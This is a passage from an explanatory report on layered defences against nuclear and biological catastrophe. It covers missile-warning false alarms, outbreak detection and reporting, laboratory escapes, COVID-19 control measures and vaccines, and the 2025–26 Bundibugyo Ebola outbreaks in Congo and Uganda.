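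Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that there are other ways to alter pathogens, which the policy doesn't address. She supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

### Which layers did best

Against deliberate opponents, the most dependable layers still work when a guard is careless or an employee is disloyal. Coded locks and low-enriched fuel, for example, work even against a thief nobody noticed. Y-12's thick walls also held, though nobody seriously tried to get through them.

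Layers that rely on people to notice something wrong did worse. Y-12's guards misread what they saw, the Luch institute missed a theft that went on for months, and the Army's vetting apparently passed the man who sent the anthrax letters. Outside inspectors did better when they could choose what to check, but Iraq kept them away from its secret sites, and Iran has kept them out of the sites that were bombed.

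This comparison rests on few known cases and omits both successful thieves and deterred ones. It also favours nuclear technology, where the essential material is rare, heavy and hard to make. Biology has no close equivalent of low-enriched fuel or a coded lock, so it must rely more on vetting, screening and a quick response.

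## Whether monitoring gives warning in time

A quick response depends on an early warning. A warning system can fail by raising a false alarm or by raising a real one too late, and designers usually reduce one kind of failure by accepting more of the other. Missile warning and disease surveillance need to make this trade-off in opposite directions because their mistakes have such different consequences.

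### How sure to be before acting

Suppose an alarm has a probability p of being real. Acting on a false alarm costs F, and failing to act on a real one costs M. If acting in time prevents the whole loss, it is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed outbreak would do 99 times as much harm as a precaution against it, officials should act on a 1% chance of an outbreak. Launching nuclear missiles over a false alarm would start a war, while a country that waits can still retaliate from its submarines. If launching over a false alarm would do 99 times as much harm as waiting during a real attack, leaders should be 99% sure that an attack is real before they launch.

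A single sensor can hardly ever make them that sure, because attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000, and a sensor detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. The table shows the expected results over 100 million days.

| Arrangement | Real attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
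| Two independent sensors that must agree | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| The same two, but 1% of false alarms affect both | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| One sensor, in a crisis that makes attack 100 times likelier | 9,900 | 10,000 | 50% |

Requiring a second sensor to agree means missing one more attack in 100, but it removes nearly all the false alarms. Most of that benefit disappears if the sensors share even a small source of error. The last row shows why a false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis. The sensor is no less accurate, but an officer has much better reason to trust it.

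### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

American missile warning uses satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars to track the missile itself. In 1979 the data went to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. The three posts also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars.

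Real sensors raise far more alarms than the one in the example. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 2,159 routine conferences of duty officers in the first half of 1980, about twelve a day. Another 69 conferences dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. Officials convened senior commanders only four times in 1979 and 1980, and have never had to convene the final conference, which includes the president.

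The most serious alarms came from computers, when the sensors had detected nothing.

| Alarm | Cause | What the screens showed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Test data in the live system | A mass attack, with over 200 missiles from submarines | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip | 2 missiles, then 200, and later 2,020 | No sensor data, and screens at different posts disagreed |
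| 6 June 1980 | The same chip | 2,000 missiles | No sensor data |

In November 1979, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. They judged the attack warning false in under six minutes, according to the memos in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard.

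The June alarms came from messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty 46-cent chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its staff could not see what the other posts were seeing.

On 3 June, within about two minutes of the first false reading, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. This did little harm and the crews could reverse it, so it made sense even if the alarm was probably false. But the senior commanders' conference did not end until 32 minutes after that reading. A Soviet land-based missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine could take less.

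Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, gives that judgment less credit. Every command post was convinced that the data were wrong, yet the officer in charge at the Pentagon still called in the senior commanders, which caused an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. The senators described this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig thinks that description is too generous and that the staff were following checklists that didn't cover what to do when they distrusted a display.

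The story of how close the alarm came to reaching President Carter is also uncertain. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, recalled that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning and told that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, while Podvig connects it with 3 June 1980, when the alarm did begin before dawn in Washington.

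NORAD addressed the causes by changing the format of the test messages and giving its staff a screen showing what they were sending out. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. The Air Force also set up a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The auditors later testified that false events still had not stopped, according to the GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

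Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that he wanted to make sure repeated false alarms did not cause officers to ignore a real one.

### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of checking its warnings, decided that the alarm was false. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that the satellite had probably detected sunlight reflected from high clouds above a missile base in Montana, which was in line with the satellite and the sun at that moment.

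Petrov could not wait for the radars, which would detect missiles only about 15 minutes later. He relied on the assumption that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. It was a good assumption, but it would not have exposed the American false alarms, which showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. The American officers had a better check, because an empty satellite display is evidence against an attack of any size.

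Petrov was probably not the last layer of protection, although popular accounts say he prevented a nuclear war. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet plans at the time were to launch only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. But he did not know that the higher centres would catch the mistake, and tension with the United States was high that autumn. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same bases from a very different angle. Sunlight could not blind both satellites at once, so the new one served as the independent second sensor in the earlier calculation.

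### The rules for reporting an outbreak

The missile officers were right to wait for confirmation. The international rules for epidemics also require a good deal of confirmation, even though with an epidemic, unlike with a missile warning, responding too late does more harm than acting on a false alarm.

The International Health Regulations, which WHO's member states adopted in 2005, oblige countries to look for unusual outbreaks and report them. National officials must assess an urgent event within 48 hours, and must notify WHO within another 24 if the event meets at least two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, or it carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. After considering the advice of an expert committee, WHO's director-general can then declare a "public health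 emergency of international concern", which was WHO's highest level of alert until 2025.

*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* points out that timely reporting depends on a country's willingness to report outbreaks as well as its ability to detect them. Governments have reason to hesitate. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, infected 185 people in South Korea and cost the country $2.6 billion in lost tourism.

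### From Wuhan to the pandemic

*COVID-19* (2021), a review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, reconstructs the early weeks of the pandemic. WHO's member states had requested the review.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2019 | A Wuhan hospital admits the first of 41 patients who later test positive |
| 24 December | Doctors send a puzzling patient's sample to a private laboratory |
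| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices |
| 31 December | WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 5 January 2020 | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | The virus's genome becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts announce that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | WHO's committee splits over declaring an emergency; Wuhan locks down |
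| 30 January | WHO declares an emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 cases in 114 countries |

WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan by three routes on the same day. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask about media reports, an online alert service carried a translated news story, and WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan. All three routes depended on warnings from the Wuhan health commission, so they were not independent layers and might have failed together if local officials had kept quiet.

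The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* describes gaps in the information China shared early in the epidemic, and attempts by the authorities to discipline people who spoke publicly about it. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January 2020, nine days before anyone published a sequence.

The Independent Panel praised Wuhan's doctors and found that the formal alert system was too slow for a fast-moving respiratory virus. WHO said the virus might spread between people, but it could have told governments to assume that it did until evidence showed otherwise. The panel also thought the outbreak probably met the conditions for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one.

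The panel's harshest finding is that most governments did little after the declaration, even though the committee that recommended it had said countries could still interrupt the spread with strong measures. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Many governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting on uncertain evidence.

Their caution had some basis. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and stopped when doctors linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis. But many early measures against COVID-19, such as testing more patients and ordering protective equipment, would have cost little if the alarm had proved false.

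### What a lost week costs

If cases double every d days, an outbreak with N cases will have

N × 2^(t/d)

cases after t days. Reported COVID-19 cases outside China rose from 98 on 30 January to about 37,000 on 11 March, which means they doubled about every five days. Wider testing explains part of the rise, so the true doubling time may have been longer. The table shows how many times larger an outbreak is when the response starts late.

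| Doubling time | One week late | Two weeks late | Four weeks late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 | 25 | 645 |
| 5 days | 2.6 | 7 | 49 |
| 20 days | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

If cases double every five days, a health service that waits four weeks to respond faces about 4,900 cases instead of 100. If each patient has 20 contacts, it has to trace 97,000 people instead of 2,000. Declaring the emergency on 22 January would have let governments start with about a third as many cases, but only if they had acted on the declaration.

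### Faster detection

Health agencies now measure these delays. Under the 7-1-7 target, which public health specialists proposed in 2021, officials should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the authorities within one day and complete the first response measures within another seven days. When researchers checked 41 past events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, 54% met the target for detection, 71% for notification and 49% for response, but only 27% met all three.

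Testing sewage can reveal an infection before anyone sees a doctor. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage, and officials offered children extra vaccine although nobody had reported a case of paralysis. The warning time gained is often short. Yale researchers who tested sewage sludge in New Haven, Connecticut, in spring 2020 found that the coronavirus signal came six to eight days before the published case counts, but only one to four days before hospital admissions. Most of the lead over case counts came from slow reporting, since the signal was at most two days ahead of the dates patients gave samples.

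Sewage tests usually look for known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a pathogen nobody expected, as it did for the Wuhan doctors in December 2019. But over seven years, a metagenomic test of spinal fluid at the University of California, San Francisco, detected only about 63% of infections, though it gave few false positives. Such testing also depends on a doctor first suspecting something unusual and sending a sample to a laboratory.

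WHO's member states amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, and the amendments took effect in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. They create a "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above the existing one. This may make it clearer when the world faces the worst kind of outbreak, but it doesn't make the first alarm come earlier. A lower level that called for inexpensive precautions would have been more useful in January 2020.

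### Two Ebola outbreaks

Two recent outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo show how much detection depends on having the right test. In Kasai province, a hospital admitted the first known patient on 20 August 2025, and the government declared an outbreak 15 days later. The cause was the most common species of Ebola virus, and laboratories already had a test for it.

The next outbreak, in the east of the country, went unnoticed for much longer. The government declared it on 15 May 2026, but genetic sequencing indicated that it had begun in February (Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026, *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*). That is a delay of 11 to 15 weeks, against a target of seven days. Doctors mistook some early cases for malaria and typhoid. Laboratories then tested for the more common virus, but the rare Bundibugyo virus was the cause,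 so a negative result could be falsely reassuring. The exact start is still disputed, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville* (2026).

Even if cases had doubled only every 20 days, they would have multiplied about 23-fold in three months. By 7 August DR Congo had confirmed 4,209 cases and 1,916 deaths, according to Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak may have begun in February* (2026), and 60 to 70% of deaths were occurring outside treatment centres. Rebel threats, strikes by unpaid health workers and the lack of an approved vaccine also contributed to the toll, so late detection does not explain all of it.

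Uganda, which knew what to look for, did much better. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) commended Uganda's rapid control of the virus and noted that the country had found no new cases since 16 July. The epidemic continued in Congo, and WHO (2026) updated its recommendations again on 27 November.

### Detection or the decision to act

For COVID-19, the decision to act was a weaker point than detection. WHO called the outbreak a pandemic 86 days after the first known hospital admission. It had learned of the outbreak within the first 15 days. Chinese experts took another 20 days to confirm publicly that the virus spread between people, WHO took ten more to declare an emergency, and most governments did little for much of the remaining 41. The virus was probably spreading before that first admission, but even if it began spreading in mid-November, detection took only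 about 40% of the time from then until WHO called the outbreak a pandemic.

In Congo in 2026, detection failed first. Officials mistook the epidemic for malaria, so they could not respond to it, and a faster decision by the committee in Geneva would not have helped. Better sequencing would have helped them, but it would have done little for governments in February 2020, which already had the genome, a test and a formal declaration of emergency.

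## Whether outbreaks can be contained and recovered from

A warning gives people only a chance to stop an outbreak. That chance is best while the pathogen is still inside a laboratory, where engineers can install layered controls in advance.

### Escapes from laboratories

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that do not make healthy adults ill, and requires little more than good hygiene. Level 2 adds restricted access and cabinets that draw air away from the worker. Level 3 laboratories have two sets of doors, filter the air they release and keep the pressure lower inside than outside, so that air flows in through any leak. At level 4, which is for viruses such as Ebola, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fixed to a closed cabinet. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues,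 2026) explains that the right level depends on the experiment as well as the microbe.

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. The laboratory had no airlock, and staff sometimes handled the virus outside the safety cabinet. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled up a service duct, but a court later acquitted the university because the prosecution could not prove this. Whatever the route, the separation between the laboratory and the rest of the building had failed. Parker died, but officials vaccinated and quarantined her contacts, and the only other person to fall ill was her mother, who recovered.

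After health authorities stopped the SARS epidemic in July 2003, the coronavirus that caused it infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. The person infected in Singapore was a student working with a West Nile virus sample contaminated with SARS virus. Garbuglia and colleagues list poor training and record-keeping among the causes.

The 2004 SARS outbreak in Beijing infected nine people and killed one, according to Fleck's *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain*. WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) reported that two researchers at the National Institute of Virology fell ill, though neither was known to have worked with live virus. Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* gives a likely explanation: staff in a general laboratory had been using virus that a level 3 laboratory had supposedly killed.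 WHO could not exclude other causes, but if this one is right, staff carried live virus out of the level 3 laboratory, so its doors and filters could not contain it. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made a similar mistake with anthrax.

The 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak in Surrey, England, began at Pirbright, where a research institute and a vaccine manufacturer shared old, defective drains. Live virus could get into those drains, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007). Construction vehicles with "relatively unrestricted access" then probably carried contaminated soil off the site, according to Building's *Final report says construction activities near the effluent drainage system caused contamination*. Investigators found nothing wrong with the air filters in the high-containment laboratories.

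Some escapes have been much larger. In 2019, a plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and let brucella bacteria escape into the air. The city had reported 10,528 cases by November 2020. Brucella rarely spreads between people, which limited the damage. An influenza strain that infected millions in 1977 was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so most specialists suspect that people reintroduced it, perhaps through a vaccine trial.

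Nobody has established whether COVID-19 belongs on this list. Many virologists think the virus jumped from animals, probably at a Wuhan market that sold live wild mammals, where many early cases clustered. Others suspect an accident at a Wuhan laboratory that studied related viruses. American intelligence agencies disagree with one another, and most hold their view with low confidence. In June 2025, a WHO expert group said that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that the group could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information it requested.

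### How often pathogens escape

Estimates of the escape rate rely on poor records. In *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Manheim and Lewis (2022) list 71 accidents and deliberate exposures. They call this a lower bound because workers, laboratories and governments all have reasons not to report incidents. An earlier review of medical papers had found only three of the 71. The number of laboratories is also uncertain, and Garbuglia and colleagues cite counts of 43, 69 and 110 for level 4 laboratories worldwide.

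Compulsory reporting gives better figures. American laboratories reported 639 possible releases of listed dangerous agents between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved an infected worker, and none of those workers infected anyone else, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. In *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) counted 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, of which 361 were confirmed exposures. In *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026) followed the 1,058 people exposed from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 96.6% were not infected, and the other 36 or so mostly caught microbes that could never cause a pandemic.

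The risk from a pandemic virus is far more disputed. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that level 3 laboratories have about two infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. If an infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting a pandemic with an enhanced influenza virus, each year of such work in one laboratory would carry a risk of

0.002 × 0.05 = 1 in 10,000, up to 0.002 × 0.6 = about 1 in 830

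Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who had made bird flu spread between ferrets, replied that his laboratory had many extra safeguards. He credited each with a further reduction in risk and arrived at less than one such event in 33 billion years. His estimate has the same weakness as General Electric's reactor estimate of 1966, because a careless or badly trained worker can defeat several safeguards at once. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study of 309 laboratory incidents from 2000 to 2021, in which 69% were attributed to procedural errors. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is also uncertain, because it rests on a few infections and on guesses about a virus that has never escaped.

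*Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* simulated such escapes and found that 5% to 15% went unnoticed. When officials noticed an escape and acted quickly, they had a better than 90% chance of containing the virus, but only if each case infected no more than 1.5 others on average, a threshold COVID-19 exceeded from the start.

### How partial measures combine

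Outside the laboratory, several weak measures can together end an epidemic. If three measures reduce transmission by fractions a, b and c, and each works equally well on whatever the others leave, the reproduction number becomes

R × (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c)

The table starts from an R of 2.5, and ignores the immunity that would eventually slow a large epidemic.

| Cuts in transmission | R | What 1,000 new cases become after ten rounds of infection |
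|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 9.5 million |
| 30% | 1.75 | 269,000 |
| 30% and 30% | 1.23 | 7,600 |
| 30%, 30% and 20% | 0.98 | 820 |

On its own, the 20% measure would do little, lowering R only from 2.5 to 2. As the third layer, it brings R just below 1, the threshold between a growing epidemic and a shrinking one. A reactor's layers have no such threshold. But with R so close to 1, the epidemic resumes if people abandon even the weakest measure.

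Measures can also overlap. For example, masks in offices prevent nothing while the offices are closed. If the other measures already prevent half of the transmission that the third measure would prevent, the third cuts transmission by only 10%, and R stays at 1.10. A loss of public trust could also make several measures fail at once, because people who stop believing the health authorities may give up masks, testing and isolation.

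### SARS and COVID-19

SARS infected about 8,100 people and killed 774 before it stopped in 2003. There was no vaccine, so health workers isolated patients and traced and quarantined their contacts. The same methods failed against COVID-19 in most countries, although each early case of either disease infected roughly two or three other people.

The main difference is when people became infectious. SARS patients shed the most virus about ten days after their symptoms began, when many were already in hospital. People with COVID-19 were most infectious around the day symptoms appeared, and some never had any. Christophe Fraser and colleagues had shown in 2004 why this matters. Let θ be the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or without them. If every patient isolates perfectly as soon as symptoms begin, the reproduction number falls to

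R × θ

so isolation alone can end an epidemic only if θ is less than 1/R. Fraser and colleagues put θ for SARS at no more than 11%. With an R of 3, perfect isolation would have reduced it to 0.33, which left plenty of room for mistakes. For COVID-19, Michael Johansson and colleagues (2021) estimated that 59% of transmission came from people without symptoms. With an R of 2.5, even perfect isolation would leave R at about 1.5.

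The 59% estimate comes from a model with assumed inputs, but isolation alone fails at any θ above 40%. Contact tracing can reach people before they have symptoms, but only if tracers work faster than the virus spreads. By March 2020, after a month in which most governments did little, many countries had far too many cases to trace that quickly.

### Did distancing and masks work?

Governments therefore added measures that applied to everyone. Jan Brauner and colleagues (2021) estimated each measure's effect by comparing when 41 countries introduced it, between January and May 2020, with the cases and deaths that followed.

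| Measure | Estimated cut in R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting gatherings to ten people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Closing schools and universities | 38% | 16% to 54% |
| Closing most non-essential businesses | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Adding a stay-at-home order | 13% | −5% to 31% |

Multiplying these effects together would reduce R by about 77%, from the study's average of 3.3 to about 0.75. This combined estimate is more certain than the estimate in any single row, because governments usually introduced several measures within days of one another, which makes their individual effects hard to separate.

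An influential earlier study of 11 European countries, by Seth Flaxman and colleagues (2020), had attributed most of the fall in transmission to lockdowns. Kristian Soltesz and colleagues found that modest changes to the study's model shifted the estimated effect to other measures. The estimates also varied over time. A group including Brauner estimated that closing schools reduced R by only about 7% in Europe's second wave, perhaps because schools had become safer or because the first estimate had included the effects of other changes made in the same weeks.

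Voluntary caution also makes it hard to measure what legal restrictions achieved. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile-phone data to track visits to American businesses in spring 2020. Visits fell by 60%, but Goolsbee and Syverson attributed only seven percentage points of that to legal restrictions, since people had started staying at home before governments told them to. This is evidence that people could reduce their contacts without an order, but it doesn't imply that reducing them was useless. In 2022, the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke averaged the results of earlier studies and estimated that lockdowns in spring 2020 had reduced COVID-19 deaths by only 0.2%. But they counted any compulsory measure as a lockdown, excluded epidemic models, and gave most of the weight in the average to a single study.

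The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, commissioned reviews of the whole literature and published its conclusions in 2023. The review of masks covered 75 studies, only four of them randomised trials. Of 47 comparisons between wearing a mask and not wearing one, 39 found fewer infections with masks. However, 91% of the observational studies had a critical risk of bias in at least one respect, often because they could not separate the effect of masks from that of other measures. The review of distancing found that no place had used just one measure at a time. It concluded that stricter measures reduced transmission more and that combinations of measures slowed or even stopped it.

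Agreement among dozens of studies is weaker evidence if they share a flaw, just as three pumps in one basement are little better than one. A randomised trial avoids most such flaws. In the largest, which included over 340,000 adults, researchers promoted masks in half of 600 Bangladeshi villages. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%, with a confidence interval from zero to 18%. The effect was small, but more than half of the people in the villages where masks were promoted still did not wear one properly, and a 9% cut could matter when combined with other controls.

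### Closing borders

Excess deaths, those above the number expected from earlier years, are a better measure than reported COVID-19 deaths because they do not depend on testing. WHO published its first estimates for 2020 and 2021 in May 2022.

| Country | Excess deaths per 100,000 people per year | Early policy |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | −28 | Closed its border in March 2020 and eliminated the virus |
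| Australia | −28 | Much the same, with some local outbreaks |
| Sweden | About 60 | Few compulsory measures |
| United Kingdom | 109 | Border largely open, late lockdown |
| United States | 140 | Partial travel bans; measures varied by state |
| Peru | 437 | Closed its border and locked down in March 2020 |

New Zealand shut out nearly all foreigners when it had only a few dozen known cases, and soon required returning citizens to spend two weeks in supervised quarantine. Strict domestic rules then ended local transmission, and most residents lived fairly normally until vaccines arrived. Fewer people died than usual, partly because influenza also almost disappeared.

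New Zealand is a remote, wealthy island country, so others could not simply have copied it, though Britain is also an island and let travellers in. Early action was not enough in Peru, which acted within about ten days of its first known case and still had one of the world's highest death rates. Many Peruvians lived on daily earnings and could not stay at home, they shopped in crowded markets, and hospitals ran short of oxygen. Closing a border keeps new cases out but does not stop the virus from spreading within the country, so its value depends on the other layers of control.

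### The preparedness index

In October 2019 NTI and researchers at Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain second. Within months, both had some of the highest reported death tolls from COVID-19. An early analysis by Tobias Aitken and colleagues (2020) found that the index predicted the burden of the disease "in the opposite direction".

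That comparison was biased against the index. Countries with high scores tend to have older populations, who were more likely to die from the virus, and they also test more people and register deaths more completely. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) instead used age-adjusted excess deaths in 183 countries to the end of 2021. They found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality, although the United States did much worse than its score predicted.

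Several of the researchers on that study worked for organisations that produce the index. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries, also adjusting for age and other factors, but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. Both results are correlations, and the two studies measured different outcomes. A possible explanation is that the index records whether a country has laboratories, plans and laws, but gives little indication of whether leaders will use them or the public will cooperate. The United States had excellent laboratories in February 2020, but the CDC's first test kits were faulty and for weeks few other laboratories could offer a test.

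### Vaccines as a recovery layer

Vaccines let most countries stop relying on distancing. Britain authorised the first fully tested one, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The fastest previous vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years. Researchers had already worked on related coronaviruses, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The epidemic also sped up the trials, because volunteers caught the virus quickly. In the Pfizer trial of about 43,000 people, 162 of those given a placebo fell ill, compared with eight of those given the vaccine, an efficacy of 95%.

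Estimates of how many lives COVID-19 vaccines saved differ widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) calculated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, while John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) put the total at about 2.5 million from 2020 to 2024. Both teams had to model how many people would have died without vaccines. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that the virus killed a smaller share of the people it infected, and the larger estimate also includes deaths prevented because vaccines slowed its spread. Even the lower figure would make vaccination one of the most effective layers of control in the pandemic.

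Rich countries bought most of the early supply of COVID-19 vaccines. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Watson and colleagues estimated that about 600,000 more people would have survived that year if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population.

### The 100-day goal in practice

In 2021 the G7 countries backed a plan to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The plan's main sponsor is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Gregory Barnsley and colleagues (2024) estimated that meeting the goal for COVID-19 would have saved about 8.3 million lives.

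The Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak that Congo declared on 15 May 2026 tested the goal. In *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (2026), Lurie and Kelland of CEPI report that their organization signed its first vaccine contracts within two weeks and that the Serum Institute of India made enough vaccine substance for the first trials in 14 days. The time from the first reported case to the start of those trials was less than half what it had been in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014. But no vaccine had been approved by day 100.

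Compared with COVID-19, the response was not especially fast.

| Stage | Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, days after the genome was public | Bundibugyo vaccines, days after the outbreak became known |
|---|---|---|
| First trial in people | 65 | 80 |
| First large trial of whether a purpose-made vaccine works | 198 | 199 |

The main Bundibugyo vaccine trial started on 26 October with an existing vaccine against the more common Ebola virus, which may offer some protection against Bundibugyo, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) announced on 30 November that the Oxford vaccine had joined the trial.

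Scientists have known about Bundibugyo virus since 2007, but there is no vaccine for it. *We Knew About the Bundibugyo Ebola Virus for 20 Years* (Jimenez and Nsofor, 2026) blames a failure to invest. A company has little to gain from a vaccine for a disease that had caused only two known outbreaks before 2026, both in poor regions, so someone else has to pay for the early trials before the next outbreak begins.

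An approved vaccine would also depend on other layers. Health workers usually give Ebola vaccines to the contacts of each patient, so they need to know who those contacts are. Lurie and Kelland warn that surveillance and contact tracing in Congo are too weak to support an effective vaccination campaign.

### One virus in two countries

Ebola should be easier to contain than COVID-19, because people spread it mainly after they fall ill and through bodily fluids. Uganda contained an outbreak that was detected when a patient who had died in a Kampala hospital tested positive on 15 May. Officials quarantined everyone who might have been exposed and opened an isolation unit within six hours. They sent surveillance teams to the Congolese border the same day and set up mobile laboratories in two border towns within 24 hours, according to Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026).

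Uganda confirmed 20 Ebola cases and two deaths before the outbreak ended in August. Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026) reports that 15 people caught the virus in Congo and five in Uganda. If those 20 people caused only the five local infections, the reproduction number in Uganda was about 0.25, achieved without a vaccine.

Congo had the same virus, but WHO's director-general said the virus "had a big head start" there. By 2 December the country had confirmed 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Health workers were following up 79% to 84% of known contacts each week, below the 95% target.

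War explains much of the gap. In early November, rebels attacked a town in North Kivu, killing 66 people, including three health workers, and burning three health facilities. Three Ebola patients and about 1,000 contacts fled (Cullinan, 2026, *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response*). The attack damaged isolation, treatment and contact tracing together, much as the war in Ukraine weakens several layers of protection at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. But the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières also complains that plenty of money has been raised and too little reaches front-line workers.

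The case counts give some reason for hope. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) reported that Congo was confirming more than 90 cases a day in mid-August. From then until 2 December, the average was about 70 a day. If these counts are a fair guide, R has stayed close to 1, and adding one modest layer of control might be enough to make the epidemic shrink. But the counts may be misleading, because failing surveillance misses cases. When the International Organization for Migration screened travellers on informal routes that the authorities did not monitor, it found 71 people with Ebola.

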